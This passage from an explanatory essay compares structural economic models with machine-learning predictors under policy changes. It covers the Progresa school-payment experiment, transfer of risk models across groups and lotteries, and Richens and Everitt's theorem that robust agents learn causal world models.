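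Wide training can make predictions worse. When Xu tested a 230-variable European Central Bank model of the euro area and the United States, wide training raised the transformer's error under a stricter monetary rule from 0.16 to 0.25. Xu attributes the increase to the network being too small for so much variety. Structural models can also predict poorly. In the basic economy, a linear approximation to the true structural model had an error of 0.80 after very large shocks, compared with 0.37 for a small neural network.

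No real data exist for regimes that no government has tried, but researchers can simulate them. Some already train on simulated histories because real ones are short. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a forecasting transformer trained on a mixture of real data and millions of histories generated by a DSGE model. A network trained this way learns the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to policy. Xu warns that if those assumptions are wrong, the network can make confident but wrong predictions in the situations where no data exist to correct it.

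### Paying children to attend school

An experiment in Mexico offers a test with real people. In the late 1990s, the Progresa programme paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The organisers chose 320 of 506 villages at random to receive the payments, which came to about a quarter of average household income. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a structural model to families who did not receive payments and used it to predict school attendance among families who did. Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, applied five machine-learning methods to nearly the same data.

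All five did better on average than the structural model, missing the true attendance rate by between 2.15 and 2.54 percentage points over eight groups of children, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. Chen concludes that the Lucas critique may have little practical importance for programmes of this kind.

The errors differ greatly between girls and boys, which the overall averages don't show. The table gives the average error for each group, in percentage points, for the structural model and two of Chen's methods, a decision tree and a random forest. A decision tree sorts children by a series of questions, such as how old they are, and a random forest combines many such trees.

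| Children | Structural model | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 6 to 11 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Aged 12 to 15 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Aged 12 to 15 and behind in school | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Aged 13 to 15, behind, and finished with primary school | 7.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

The ranking depends on the last row. Without it, the structural model's average error is 1.1 points, while every machine-learning method has an error of at least 2.0. The group in that row contained only 66 girls and 96 boys in Todd and Wolpin's sample, so chance alone could easily move their attendance rates by five or six points.

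The decision tree didn't use household income, so, as Chen notes, it could not reflect any effect of the payments. Yet its average error was 2.5 points, compared with 5.3 points for simply assuming that children in the paid villages attended as often as those in the unpaid villages that year. Its advantage must have come from something else that differed between the two groups of children. Some of its inputs may already have changed because of the programme. For example, Chen's data included the share of a family's older girls who had ever attended secondary school, which the payments may have raised by the time of the test.

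The policy change had a larger effect on girls aged 12 to 15 than on boys of the same age. Girls' attendance was 76% in the paid villages and 67% in the unpaid ones, while boys' attendance was 77% in both. A method that ignored the payments could therefore do well for boys, but it needed some other way to predict the girls' higher attendance in the paid villages.

Chen also simulated each family's decisions year by year from the parents' marriage onwards. The structural model's errors stayed at about 10 points or less, while some of the machine-learning methods were off by more than 30. Those methods also had to predict income, pregnancies and school failures, and errors in one year carried over to the next. Centaur has similar trouble when it generates a series of choices instead of predicting the next one. None of the simulated families received payments, so these results aren't evidence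 about a change of regime.

A more ambitious use of such experiments is to guide decisions in another country. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, used the Mexican results to recommend which children in Morocco should receive payments, then evaluated the recommendations against a later experiment there. Two methods did best: a simple one that assumed Moroccan children would respond like Mexican children of the same age and sex, and a structural model of how families plan over time. A random forest and a second, more flexible structural model did worse. The random forest had apparently picked up differences between children that were specific to Mexico. The less flexible methods thus did better, whether structural or not, but these results are preliminary and cover only one pair of countries.

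### New people and new choices

Families in Morocco and Mexico differ, and so do their circumstances. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) provide a way to separate these two sources of difficulty for a predictor. They collected data from 44 groups of people who had taken part in experiments on risk. Participants stated the guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing.

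Andrews and colleagues compared economic models of risk with two flexible machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest. When they trained and tested both kinds of model on the same group of people, the machine-learning methods predicted better in 38 of the 44 groups, though only narrowly. On average, the best economic model, prospect theory, had an error 6% larger than the random forest's. Prospect theory assumes that people misjudge probabilities and value gains and losses differently, and it has just four adjustable numbers.

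They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided its error on the second group by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to that group. In 90% of cases this ratio was between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred as well as prospect theory, but its worst failures were much worse.

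The failures came mainly from new lotteries rather than new people. In one study, participants from 30 countries had valued almost the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the comparison with only these data, every method had practically the same range of transfer errors. The random forest did especially badly when the training lotteries had the same prizes and differed only in probabilities, where its error was typically more than five times that of prospect theory.

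One of their examples shows why. Someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. The simplest economic model assumes that the value of z dollars to this person is zᵃ, so that

3ᵃ = 0.5 × 10ᵃ,

which gives an a of about 0.58. Next, the person faces a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, and values it at $11. The economic model puts the new prizes and probabilities into the same formula:

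cᵃ = 0.1 × 20ᵃ + 0.9 × 10ᵃ,

and c comes out at a little under $11. A decision tree trained on the first lottery predicts $3 again, although the new lottery can't pay less than $10.

The economic model succeeds because it separates what the person wants, summarised by a, from the options the person faces. When the options change, it keeps a and recalculates the choice. A change of policy regime is usually a change of this kind, because the same people face new prices, payments or rules. Prospect theory makes this separation with only four numbers, while a more accurate predictor may not make it at all. The separation has to be roughly right, since the formula would be useless if people's attitude to risk changed completely with every new lottery.

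These results don't show that every learned predictor has the same weakness. The two machine-learning methods were much simpler than current neural networks, and in the main comparison each was trained on data from only one group of people. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups at a time, the advantage of the economic models shrank. Centaur, trained on 160 experiments, still predicted well when a third slot machine was added. Enough variety in the training data can evidently make up for some missing structure, as it did in DSGE-Gym.

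### When adapting requires a causal model

If a predictor stayed accurate through every possible change, it would be hard to maintain that it had learned only surface patterns. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. A causal model of a set of variables consists of a diagram showing which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities

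P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ).

Intervening on one variable replaces that variable's factor in the product and leaves the others unchanged, so a causal model also gives the probabilities after any intervention. These can't be worked out from the overall probabilities alone.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an "agent" is any system that chooses among options, including a predictor that chooses a forecast. Its *regret* is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is low under a sufficiently large set of interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and when regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most proportional to it.

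A simplified version of the proof uses bets. Suppose a forecaster wins $1 for correctly guessing whether farmers will plant more wheat, and we want to know what it has learned about the effect of a high price. We tell it that with probability q the board will force the price up, and that otherwise the board will ban new planting. If a high price leads farmers to plant more with probability p, the chance of more planting is qp, and the best guess switches from "no" to "yes" when qp passes one half. If the forecaster switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. We can therefore infer a causal probability from its bets without asking for it directly. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind recover the whole model, including the relations between variables that the forecaster can't observe.

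The theorem applies to an agent of any design, however it was trained, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every intervention of a certain type on every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of these interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent receives a description of each change, as Gupta and Imas's first transformer received the new parameters. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that could cope without the description could also cope with it.

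The result also requires that the agent's decision not affect the outcome. An ordinary forecast meets this condition, but the museum's published waiting times don't. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the outcome.

None of the predictors tested in this section comes close to meeting these conditions. Xu's transformer was robust to the regimes in its training data, and Gupta and Imas's worked in settings similar to those it had trained on. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that either had learned how people make decisions. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model, even where one would help. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, as the habit and expectation accounts of the wheat farmers do under a single rule, more training on the same data can't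 distinguish between them.

Lucas's problem also complicates the idea of an intervention. When the wheat board changes its rule, farmers respond differently to the same price, so more than one factor in the product changes. Richens and Everitt note that many methods for discovering causes assume that each factor can change independently, which amounts to assuming that no agents took part in producing the data. A causal model can still represent the farmers if it includes the board's rule among the causes of planting. How the farmers respond to the rule then stays fixed when the rule changes.

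But such a model could link the rule directly to planting without representing what farmers expect. Ruling this out requires changes that affect farmers' expectations separately from the rule. If the board secretly adopts the new rule, farmers will at first keep planting 1.8 extra fields per dollar. If they believe a false rumour that the board has adopted it, they will plant only 0.4 per dollar. A model with the direct link would get both cases wrong, even if it had correctly predicted the effects of every publicly announced rule.
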